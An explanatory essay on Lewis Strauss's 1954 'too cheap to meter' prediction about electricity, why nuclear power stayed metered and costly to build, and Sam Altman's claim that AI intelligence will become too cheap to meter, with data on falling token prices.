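# "Too cheap to meter": Lewis Strauss's 1954 prediction and the promise of abundant AI

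## What Strauss predicted in 1954, and how the phrase was turned against nuclear power

"Too cheap to meter" comes from a speech that Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave to a group of science writers in New York on September 16, 1954. He predicted that the next generation would have electricity so cheap that nobody would bother to measure how much each home used. Nuclear plants now run in about thirty countries, but customers still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour. The phrase has become a standard warning about technology forecasts, though since 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has used it in earnest about artificial intelligence.

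People still argue about what Strauss predicted, and any lesson drawn from the prediction's failure depends on the answer. Part of the nuclear industry holds that he had in mind a different technology from the one that disappointed, in which case his forecast may only be early. It is also not certain whether he was speaking for the government or only for himself.

### Nuclear power in September 1954

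All of today's nuclear power plants work by fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms such as uranium. Fusion, which drives the hydrogen bomb, releases energy by joining light atoms. In September 1954 the United States had no commercial nuclear plant.

The AEC was a civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and was also supposed to find peaceful uses for the atom. The 1946 law that created it made nuclear technology a government monopoly. Private citizens could not own nuclear material or hold patents on its use, as the energy journalist Kennedy Maize recounts in Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*. Strauss had wanted to study physics but never went to college. He had sold shoes for his family's firm, worked as private secretary to Herbert Hoover, made a fortune in investment banking and risen to rear admiral in the wartime Navy. President Eisenhower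 made him chairman of the AEC in July 1953. By the time of the speech he had many enemies among scientists, because in June 1954 he had written the majority opinion that ended the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets.

The civilian side of the program was just starting. In December 1953 Eisenhower told the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" address that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future". On August 30, 1954 he signed a new Atomic Energy Act that opened the field to private business. A week later, ten days before Strauss's speech, he broke ground for a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. In *Informal Talk as Delivered Yesterday by Lewis L. Strauss*, an address to the National Press Club, Strauss (1955) said he expected the plant to feed 60,000 kilowatts into the grid around Pittsburgh by 1957.

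Few people outside the government were eager for nuclear power, so if Strauss wanted the public to care about it, he had to promote it. Utilities burned cheap coal and saw no business case for reactors, according to Power Magazine, and a 1953 University of Michigan survey found that most of the public was not excited about atomic energy. Time reported that when AEC commissioner Thomas Murray announced plans for a full-scale power reactor, he complained that too many Americans answered "So what?" to warnings about losing the nuclear power race.

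### What a meter is for

Metering means measuring how much each customer uses and charging for that amount. The alternative is a flat fee, which does not depend on use. The better choice for a seller depends on its fixed and marginal costs. Fixed costs, such as the cost of building a reactor, stay the same however much the seller produces. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, here one more kilowatt-hour.

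A coal plant burns more coal for every extra kilowatt-hour, so customers who use more electricity cost the utility more, and a meter measures how much they use. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, points out that most of a nuclear plant's costs are fixed. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, concludes that a utility could sell nuclear electricity without meters. Each customer would pay a flat fee for the most power they wanted available at any one time, and a device on the line would stop them from drawing more.

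"Too cheap to meter" is literally a claim about marginal cost. It means that an extra kilowatt-hour would cost so little that measuring it would not be worth the trouble, though a household might still owe a large flat fee every month. Most people who have quoted Strauss take him to have promised very low bills.

### The speech

Strauss spoke at a National Association of Science Writers dinner at the Waldorf Astoria hotel, according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter*. Two weeks earlier, Corbin Allardice's memo to Strauss, *National Association of Science Writers Address* (1954), had told him to expect the country's top science writers, all the wire services and the main big-city newspapers. Allardice saw the speech as a chance to answer the columnists who had been attacking Strauss and the AEC. He also wanted Strauss to explain radioactive fallout from hydrogen bombs, and enclosed draft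 remarks on how it could endanger people across thousands of square miles.

The passage that became famous is much more optimistic. Much of the speech covered the discovery of fission, its uses and its prospects as a source of power. Strauss recalled a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had written sixteen years earlier about the possibility of a chain reaction. Before turning to the future, he said that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions", but "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, quotes these words in *Too Cheap to Meter*, the NRC's history of the phrase.

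Just before the famous sentence, Strauss quoted Lawrence Hafstad, who ran the AEC's reactor development. Hafstad was in Brussels that day and expected someone to ask him when the United States would have industrial atomic power. His answer, which did not mention price, was "from 5 to 15 years", depending on how hard the country pushed the work.

Strauss went on to list the transmutation of elements, "unlimited power", the use of tracer atoms to study living cells and the secret of photosynthesis, which he thought scientists were about to uncover. All this had come "in 15 short years". Some readers have taken those years as a forecast, but they fit the past better, since scientists had discovered fission at the end of 1938. From there he moved to the next generation:

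- "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter";
- they would know great regional famines only from history;
- they would travel over and under the seas and through the air, fast and with little danger;
- they would live far longer, as medicine overcame disease and learned why people age.

He called this "the forecast for an age of peace". Cheap electricity was one of several advances he predicted, and he gave no date for any of them more specific than the lifetime of "our children". He also did not say what would generate the electricity, which became important later.

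A few days later, reporters on the national radio program *Meet the Press* asked Strauss about the remark and about the prospects for "commercial power from atomic piles", as fission reactors were first called. Strauss replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have such power, "just as we have water today that's too cheap to be metered". The comparison was natural in New York, where many buildings then paid for water by their size and number of fixtures (the city later brought in meters to save water). Strauss, who was 58, added that the day might be "close at hand" and said, "I hope to live to see it." He committed himself further in this answer than he had at the dinner, because he was responding to a question about fission on national radio.

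### How people took it at the time

The next day's *New York Times* led with the electricity, which Strauss had mentioned as one item in a list. The headline was "Abundant Power From Atom Seen", and a line beneath it mentioned electricity too cheap for our children to meter. Todayinsci's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* reproduces a version of the passage credited to the newspaper, which puts the electricity before the transmutation of elements, reversing the order of the speech.

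William Laurence, the paper's Pulitzer Prize-winning science reporter, was in the audience and used the phrase prominently in articles and a book. But even he explained it as a narrower claim about the price of fuel, which is only one part of what a customer pays for. According to the NRC's account, he expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within ten years that only hydroelectric dams, which need no fuel, could compete.

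The power companies, which would have to buy the reactors, were embarrassed by the slogan from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, an Ohio utility, called "too cheap to meter" a "myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" and worried that utilities would find it harder to explain their charges. It added that, in the meantime, the industry would be glad of many more homes "with a meter in each and every one".

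Strauss's prediction went further than any goal his own agency, the AEC, had set. In May 1953, shortly before he became chairman, the AEC sent Congress a policy statement that made "economically competitive nuclear power" the national goal. Physics Today's *Industrial Atomic Power* printed the statement in full. The article also reported on four groups of companies that had studied reactors for the AEC. All four concluded that no reactor they could build soon would pay for itself by selling electricity alone. A reactor would also have to sell plutonium to the government, the only buyer. A few months before Strauss's speech, the AEC again told Congress that it hoped to lower the cost of nuclear power to about that of conventional power.

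Strauss also stuck to that line when he spoke as chairman. In his National Press Club address, four months after the dinner, he said the purpose of the coming reactors was to get their electricity "down to a competitive basis" with coal and oil. The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported that in June 1956 he opposed a large government reactor-building program and told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States was not in a "kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. He did not run his agency as if unmetered power were on the way, which is some evidence that his disclaimer at the dinner was sincere.

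The fullest collection of such statements is a survey by Morgan Brown, a nuclear engineer, for the Canadian Nuclear Society. In most of the dozens of remarks Brown gathered from the period, people in the field expected nuclear power to struggle to compete with coal and perhaps, with time, to come close. In a letter published in Canadian Consulting Engineer as *Nuclear expert defends the technology* (2003), he quoted Sir John Cockcroft, a leader of the British program, who said in 1951 that nuclear electricity would probably be "somewhat more expensive" than electricity from coal, and that the aim was to have more power in total.

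The AEC's testimony and the utilities' scorn support Brown's account, although he worked in the industry and may have picked his quotations to defend it. The utilities had no wish to protect Strauss. James Ramey, who later served as an AEC commissioner, recalled that "Nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously."

### From slogan to taunt

People took the phrase seriously once nuclear power was in trouble. In the four years before the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, utilities cancelled 40 reactor orders, and by the mid-1980s they had cancelled another 61, according to the Wilson Quarterly. A poll just before the accident found 53 percent of Americans in favor of more nuclear plants and 29 percent against. Afterwards, opponents were in the majority for the first time.

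The phrase suited critics of the industry well because it was short, it came from the government's chief promoter of atomic energy, and anyone with an electricity bill could check it. According to the NRC history, critics argue that Strauss was talking about nuclear power and that, as chairman of the AEC, he was also speaking for the young industry.

Strauss said that "electrical energy" would be too cheap to meter, but the blog Atomic Insights complains that the common version has him saying it of nuclear power. The blog estimates that people have used this version hundreds or even thousands of times to argue that nuclear engineers were either bad forecasters or liars. A column in the Prince George Citizen, a Canadian newspaper, is typical. It quotes Strauss, adds that he was referring to the cost of nuclear power, and later calls his remark an "original promise" that never quite came true,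 although Strauss had presented it as his own prediction.

### Did Strauss mean fusion?

The industry's main defense is that Strauss was thinking of fusion. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, first made this argument in a 1980 article, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. The article drew on the opinions of Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. Richard Pfau, who wrote a biography of Strauss, took this view. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, was still making the argument in 2003, when he told a conference that the "unfortunate quote" had plagued the industry since its early days and had never been about fission.

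Some evidence supports the claim that Strauss meant fusion. In 1954 the AEC was running a secret fusion program, Project Sherwood. Strauss championed it and was one of the strongest supporters of keeping it secret, so he could not have named it in front of reporters. That would explain why a speech with so much about fission leaves out the source of the power in this passage. The program's budget rose from $1.7 million in 1954 to $4.7 million in 1955. In June 1954, three months before the speech, its scientists finished a preliminary study of a fusion plant that would produce 5,000 megawatts, more than eighty times the output planned for Shippingport, at a capital cost of $209 per kilowatt. If Strauss knew of that study and believed it, "unlimited power" was a fair description. The Forum's article added that Strauss well understood that ordinary nuclear power would not pay for some years,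 and that he might have been thinking of his "children's, children's, children".

Wellock checked Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library and found nothing to support this account. The staff's suggestions for the speech dealt with the new Atomic Energy Act, Atoms for Peace, Shippingport, declassification and medical isotopes. On their own, these suggestions are only weak evidence against the account, since nobody would expect notes for a public speech to mention a secret program.

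Strauss's public statements are harder to reconcile with the claim that he meant fusion. His son and Pfau cited the line about power "in five to fifteen years", which the *Times* had attributed to Strauss, as a sign that he did. But the estimate came from Hafstad, whose job was to develop fission reactors. When the *Meet the Press* reporters asked about atomic piles, Strauss answered with the same prediction. He could have told them that cheap power from piles was a long way off without revealing Sherwood. Instead he said it might be close at hand and that he hoped to see it himself, which does not fit a vision meant for his great-grandchildren.

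When Strauss revealed the fusion program in August 1955, he said there had been "nothing in the nature of breakthroughs" and described fusion power as a "very long range—and I would accent the word 'very'—prospect". The simpler reading is that he was hopeful about fission and cautious about fusion all along, though he might have lost confidence in fusion over the eleven months since the speech, or have been playing down a program that was still mostly secret. According to the NRC history, neither the public nor the power industry doubted in the years after the speech that he meant fission.

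Wellock concludes that each side is partly right. The critics are right that Strauss was predicting cheap power from fission within the foreseeable future. The industry is right that he was speaking for himself, and its own executives had rejected the idea in print while he was still in office. That he was speaking for himself is a better defense of the industry than of Strauss, because he was at the dinner as chairman of the AEC, knew from a memo how many newspapers would be there, and repeated the prediction on the radio within days.

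## Why nuclear electricity stayed on the meter, and the lessons drawn from it

The optimists of 1954 were right that nuclear fuel would be cheap. In 2023, fuel for American reactors cost about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Costs in Context* (2025). Electricity stayed on the meter because fuel was never much of what customers paid for, and in most countries reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them.

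### How much of a bill is fuel

Suppose a household pays $100 a month for electricity. In *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (2018), Branko Terzic divides up such a bill using assumptions for 1957, the year Shippingport opened. Generation accounts for $40, and the other $60 pays for power lines, billing and the utility's other work. Fuel and other costs that vary with output make up 4 to 5 percent of the cost of nuclear generation, or $1.60 to $2 of the bill. If every power plant were nuclear and the uranium were free, the household would still owe about $98.

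Fuel's share is larger in current figures. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, puts the average cost of generation at American plants in 2023 at $31.76 per megawatt-hour (a thousand kilowatt-hours). Fuel was $5.32 of that, or about 17 percent. If generation is still 40 percent of the bill, free uranium would cut the household's $100 bill by $6.70, to about $93. Fuel's full share, and therefore the saving, would be smaller because the institute leaves out interest, depreciation, property taxes and investors' returns. The largest cost it counts is operations, at $19.38, more than half of which is labor.

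The utility executives who called Strauss's phrase a myth had this same fact in mind, but they were thinking about the size of the bill, while Terzic considers whether the meter was worth its cost. He supposes that metering also cost about 2 percent of the total, so a utility would have spent as much on measuring the electricity as on the fuel to make it. It could have dropped the meters, charged everyone a flat fee of about $98 and been no worse off. On that reading Strauss "could have been right", and the executives were right too, since the household would save almost nothing. Terzic also quotes experts who complained in 1917 that meters cost so much to buy, maintain and read that serving small customers was prohibitively expensive.

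Terzic's conclusion depends heavily on how small the fuel share is, because people tend to use more of anything they don't pay for by the unit. If the household used 50% more electricity without a meter, the extra fuel would cost at most $1 on his figures, and removing the meter would still save money. On the 2023 figures, the extra fuel would cost $3.35, more than the meter did. The extra use would also require more power plants, unless the flat fee came with a cap on how much power each home could draw at once. And most grids mix nuclear plants with coal and gas plants, which burn more fuel for every extra kilowatt-hour. Terzic says he is not arguing against meters, only for giving Strauss a little more credit.

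### What happened to construction costs

With fuel so cheap, the price of nuclear electricity depends mainly on what the plant costs to build. Researchers usually compare plants by their overnight cost per kilowatt of capacity, meaning what construction would cost if it took one night and the builders paid no interest. In the United States this figure rose from roughly $1,000 in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, as Roger Pielke Jr. recounts in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Construction also slowed down. Builders needed between 40 and 60 months for a plant that opened in the 1960s, but a decade later 150 to 200 months was normal for reactors of the same types.

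*A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (Koomey and Hultman, 2007) calculates the full cost of electricity as it left the plant for each of 99 American reactors, and compares the results with forecasts for the next generation of reactors. Some forecasts of building costs, building times and running costs were so far below the historical medians that Koomey and Hultman thought they needed special justification.

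Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, found that real costs rose substantially even in France, whose program he considers arguably the most successful in any industrialized country. France had central decision-making, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times, while in the United States many utilities ordered many different designs. The American approach may therefore not fully explain why costs rose. Shangwei Liu, a researcher at Harvard, says in a talk, *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, that French costs stayed fairly stable while builders repeated a design and jumped when they moved to a larger, more complicated one.

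The widest survey is the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016). It covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously, by half between the first reactor in 1971 and the latest ones. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

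Two groups published replies. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, pointed out that even on these numbers, costs seemed to fall in the modern era in only one of the seven countries, South Korea. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no outsider had audited them. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, noted that the original paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 26 or 28 in different places, and suspected that some of the costs were estimates for unfinished plants.

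The bigger dispute was about interest. Lovering and colleagues left it out to separate the cost of the technology from the effects of interest rates and delays. The critics replied that long construction times are part of the technology. Gilbert and colleagues cite the paper's own figure that interest made up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor on average. Koomey and colleagues calculate that adding interest and some engineering and start-up costs that the official French accounts had left out would raise France's total from €73 billion to €106 billion. Overnight cost is a reasonable way to compare designs, but the critics' measure is better for household bills because a utility has to recover the interest from its customers.

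### Vogtle and the Chinese reactors

The latest American reactors are units 3 and 4 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the estimated cost of the pair rose from $14 billion at first to $25 billion in 2020. The final cost was about $36 billion, according to Mark Winfield's *Big Reactors in Small Provinces* (The Energy Mix, 2026). That is more than $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Georgia Power's rates rose nearly 24 percent when the reactors entered service, the largest increase in the company's history. The only other American project of the period, V.C. Summer in South Carolina, ended in 2017 after its owners had spent $9 billion.

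Winfield, who argues against a new reactor in New Brunswick, cites estimates that a new plant would have to charge from about 25 to more than 40 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour just to cover its capital cost. Fuel at half an American cent would be about 3 percent of even the lowest estimate. That is slightly less than the share Terzic assumed for 1957, but this doesn't help customers, since fuel's share shrank only because other costs grew.

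China has controlled the cost of building reactors much better. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States. Liu and colleagues mainly credit China's policy of replacing imported parts with Chinese ones, some of which cost half as much, along with stable regulation and cheap loans to state-owned companies. They say South Korea cut its costs by building up domestic suppliers in a similar way.

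These figures also lack an independent audit. In his talk, Liu says he compiled them from news stories, yearbooks, industry reports and environmental filings, and removed interest by assuming a rate of 3.5 percent. He used final costs where he could, which matters because some Chinese projects also ran over budget, including the Taishan plant, which cost about 70 percent more than first estimated. The gap between China and the United States is probably too wide for errors in these figures to explain, but the exact Chinese trend is less certain. Even on Liu's numbers, China has stopped costs from rising but has not sharply reduced them.

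### Why reactors became so expensive

Engineers expected reactors to get cheaper as more were built. They express this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. Forecasts for nuclear plants typically use a learning rate of 1 to 10 percent. Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated a rate of minus 115 percent for 107 American plants, meaning that costs more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American companies built in large numbers, and for three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

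Many researchers think nuclear power stayed expensive because reactors are huge and built on site, one at a time. Factories make solar panels and wind turbines in large numbers, so each improvement carries over to the next batch. Lessons from a reactor site in Georgia may be of little use in Finland, where the ground, workers and rules are different. Gilbert and colleagues support this explanation with a comparison of cost overruns. The average overrun was 117 percent for reactors and 71 percent for hydroelectric dams, which are also vast and built on site, compared with 13 percent for coal, gas and similar plants, 8 percent for wind farms and 1 percent for solar facilities. South Korea and China are the main difficulty for this explanation, since their reactors are large and site-built too.

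The rival explanation is that nuclear power was getting cheaper until regulation and public opposition reversed the trend. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, reanalyzed the data that Lovering and colleagues had collected and split them at the point where each country's costs began to rise. In the United States, the learning rate was 23 percent before that point, in the late 1960s, and minus 94 percent after it. Lang calculates that if the early trend had continued, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881. He sees no physical or technical reason why the trend could not have continued, and points to South Korea, where he puts the learning rate since 1972 at 33 percent. The rate is 12 percent if one counts only the reactors in Korea itself. He names growing fear of nuclear accidents as a likely cause of the reversal, though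 his paper does not study causes. In his account, the protest movement encouraged this fear, and politicians and regulators responded to it.

Lang's early trend is a weak basis for such a long projection. It starts with demonstration reactors of a few tens of megawatts and continues with plants from the mid-1960s that manufacturers sold under turnkey contracts, at an agreed price for a finished plant. Koomey and colleagues doubt that either group is a good guide to the thousand-megawatt reactors that followed. The timing is also ambiguous, because costs turned upward about a decade before Three Mile Island, when protest was growing but reactors were also getting much bigger. Ted Nordhaus, writing in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, stresses that costs "went through the roof" for the third of the American fleet still under construction at the time of the accident.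 Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs, but note that 40 percent of American cancellations came before it.

The most direct evidence on regulation comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues, who divided the cost of one common type of plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72 percent of the increase, although the reactor design had stayed the same. According to a 1988 government cost database, the reasons indirect costs rose included a growing number of safety rules, repeated design changes to satisfy them, work that crews had to redo and low morale.

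The researchers modeled the cost of the containment building in more detail. This is the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident, and its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work, and about another 30 percent to research and design changes, some of which were also meant to improve safety. Regulation therefore probably accounted for more than 30 percent of the increase, but the building's direct cost was only 3 or 4 percent of a plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987.

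Much of the remainder looks like bad management. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because materials or tools had not arrived, too many people were working in one place, or crews had conflicting schedules. At Vogtle and V.C. Summer, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's cost guidelines assume. American companies started no reactors between the 1979 accident and 2009, so many of the people who knew how to build one had retired or moved on. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes similar trouble with workers, suppliers and quality control in France and Finland, and blames heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

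Evidence from China is mixed on whether countries that keep building reactors improve steadily, as one would expect if lost practice were the main problem. Liu found no statistically significant learning for one of China's two main designs. He found some for the other, but could not separate it from the effects of switching to domestic parts and building several units on one site. A steady stream of orders may help mainly by keeping suppliers in business.

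No single cause explains the whole record. The experience of South Korea and China suggests that costs don't have to rise, and France's suggests that American regulators aren't the only reason they do. In the most optimistic version of the regulation argument, which Crawford (2021) summarizes from a book by Jack Devanney, nuclear power could be safe and cost 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be cheaper than coal, but a utility would still have good reason to charge for it by the kilowatt-hour. Even if generation cost nothing, the household with the $100 bill would still owe $60.

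### The lessons people have drawn

The usual lesson is that promoters talk about the cost that is about to disappear and forget the ones that will remain. This fits Laurence, who wrote about the price of fuel, but is less fair to the utilities and the AEC, which knew that reactors were expensive. Their successors wrongly expected construction costs to fall with practice, and planners kept expecting this long after the evidence had turned against it. The much-discussed "nuclear renaissance" around the start of this century produced only a few orders, all of which went badly, according to the Cato Institute's *Next Nuclear Renaissance*.

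Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy, calls nuclear power a "successful failure" in *"Too Cheap to Meter" Nuclear Power Revisited* (2016). Fission supplied more than 10 percent of American electricity by 1977 and 20 percent by 1991, a faster rise than that of wind and solar between the 1990s and when Smil was writing. In 2016 the American share was still almost 20 percent, and the French share was 77 percent. Smil considers nuclear power a failure because it fell short of expectations, some of which were bolder than Strauss's. In 1971 Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate who was then chairman of the AEC, predicted that reactors would generate nearly all the world's electricity by 2000. He also foresaw nuclear-powered tankers and underground cities in caverns dug with nuclear explosives.

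Smil treats whether nuclear power became as cheap as promised and whether it became a major source of electricity as separate questions, which the slogan conflates. A technology can fall far short of a promise about price and still become a major source of power, because it only has to be worth buying. American utilities bought about a hundred reactors with no prospect of giving up their meters.

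One can also object to drawing any general lesson from Strauss, because a single quotation chosen for being wrong can't show how often forecasts go wrong. He offered his prediction as a personal opinion, and people in the industry dismissed it at the time. Writers repeat it because it failed so memorably. Anyone who wanted to show that nuclear experts were sober forecasters could quote Sir John Cockcroft instead.

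This is correct about the quotation, but it does not defend the industry's forecasting in general, and there is plenty of evidence on that apart from Strauss. Lang cites a 1970s workshop on energy strategy that expected the world to have between 913 and 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. In 2015 it had 383. More than 97 percent of the 180 reactors in Gilbert and colleagues' sample went over budget. According to a survey that Eash-Gates and colleagues cite, American plants begun after 1970 went over budget by 241 percent on average, even before interest. Utilities committed billions of dollars based on such estimates, so the estimates are a better test of expert judgment than a remark at a dinner. But they test only one industry, and the builders of wind and solar farms came much closer to their budgets.

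## The case that intelligence will become too cheap to meter

When Strauss made his prediction, the United States had no commercial nuclear plant, so he had no record of prices to go on. Altman can draw on prices since 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to language models. The price of matching an earlier model's performance has fallen steeply, though researchers' recent estimates of the annual decline range from about 40 percent to about 97 percent. But the best model on sale often costs as much as the one it replaced, or more.

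### Tokens and how companies bill for them

AI companies usually bill by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. A word is about one and a half tokens, according to jyn's blog post *tokens too cheap to meter* (2026). Developers who build a model into their software pay more for each token it writes than for each token it reads. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) lists prices of 15 cents per million tokens read and 60 cents per million written, and equates a million tokens with roughly 2,500 pages of a book. At those prices, a one-page summary of a 50-page contract costs about a third of a cent, with $0.003 for the 20,000 tokens read and $0.00024 for the 400 written.

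A low price per token does not guarantee a cheap result. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for those tokens too. A small, cheap model may also need more tokens, because it has to think longer or correct its first attempt. The better studies therefore measure the cost of a finished task.

Most people who use chatbots are already not billed by usage. They use a free version or pay a flat monthly fee, though providers usually limit heavy use. The prediction that intelligence will become too cheap to meter is bolder when it extends to the developers and companies that pay by the token.

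### Altman's use of the phrase

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman described intelligence too cheap to meter as a goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini that July, he presented its prices as a step towards that goal. According to OpenAI, the model's tokens cost 99 percent less than those of text-davinci-003, a weaker model from 2022.

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, Sam Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He called the trend "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law for computer chips, which he described as a doubling every 18 months.

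Altman's example is wrong as stated. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50, a fivefold drop, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Altman was probably thinking of GPT-4o mini, which cost 26 cents, or 144 times less than GPT-4. It scored a little below GPT-4 on a standard test of general knowledge, though users preferred its answers in chat.

The same data better support the tenfold rate. The cheapest model that could match GPT-3 on the general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and 7 cents in October 2024, a price drop of slightly more than tenfold a year.

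Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "Intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." A month later he told a Federal Reserve conference that "we're about to deliver" it (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*, Fortune). He described a coding task that would once have taken an expert days, and that AI had finished in five minutes for less than a dollar's worth of tokens. He also said that the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the last five years. That rate is doubtful for the start of the period. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) records that GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens when OpenAI began selling it in June 2020, the same price that Epoch AI gives for November 2021.

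### The argument step by step

The argument begins with chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. That improvement alone would halve the cost of computing every 1.7 years. The gains come in spurts, as buyers move to each new generation of chips.

Better algorithms have lowered prices more than better chips have. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of algorithms by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because many sellers compete to run these models for customers, they can't charge much more than the computing costs. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers attributed a price fall of about threefold a year to better algorithms. Multiplying that by the gain from chips gives a fall of roughly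 four and a half fold a year, not counting any reduction in the profit margins of companies that don't release their models.

"Better algorithms" covers several separate improvements:

- Many newer models use only part of themselves for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 37 billion at a time, which Du calculates as an 18-fold saving in computing.
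- Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, a method called distillation.
- Models have learned to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 one OpenAI model wrote about 43 million tokens to get 27 percent of the problems right. In December a newer one needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the saving was only about threefold in eight months.
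- The software that runs the models has improved too. jyn cites a test in which a widely used open-source program became about 40 percent more energy-efficient in 15 months.

These gains could run out. Epoch AI expects that below some size a model will be too small to have strong general abilities, however well its developers train it. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models seem more brittle than you would expect from their benchmark scores.

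Altman next considers how data centers and the chips inside them, which are expensive, will be built. He expects robots eventually to do this work, including mining the minerals, driving the trucks and building more robots. As data center production gets automated, he writes, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity." Past price falls are weak evidence for this forecast, because they came mostly from better models and software. Altman gives no date for it, saying only that he expects the 2030s to bring abundant intelligence and energy.

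Even if every step succeeds, intelligence would not literally be too cheap to meter, because electricity is metered. Altman talked in 2026 about selling intelligence by the meter. But a seller might not bother to meter ordinary users. Altman puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, so someone who asked 100 questions a day would use about 12 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $1.24 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company could easily include that in a flat fee or give it away. It would be less willing to do so for a customer with a thousand AI agents working around the clock.

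The claim could also come true literally. jyn expects models as good as today's best to run on ordinary consumer hardware within three to six years. People who owned that hardware could use a model without paying an AI company, and their only metered expense would be electricity. Newer models would be better by then, so this would work only for people content with today's level of ability, which would probably be enough for a great many everyday tasks.

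### How fast prices are falling

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year, over the last three years. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on games. Roodman and Bye calculate that the overall decline was 54 times faster than that of electricity prices in the century up to 1973, which still left customers paying by the kilowatt-hour.

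Their main example is a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 percent at an average cost of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. This drop of about 725-fold is unusually large. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time.

The price of a new ability falls fastest at first. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a given score and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If the slowdown continues, old abilities will keep getting cheaper, but their prices will not quickly approach zero.

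In CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026), Benjamin Dichter, who works at a neuroscience software company, found an even steeper fall in price. He used data from Artificial Analysis, a testing company that combines nine evaluations into one score and measures each model's cost per task. A level of ability that cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 cost 2.2 cents in August. He estimates that over a full year, the price of a given level fell to about a thirtieth of what it had been.

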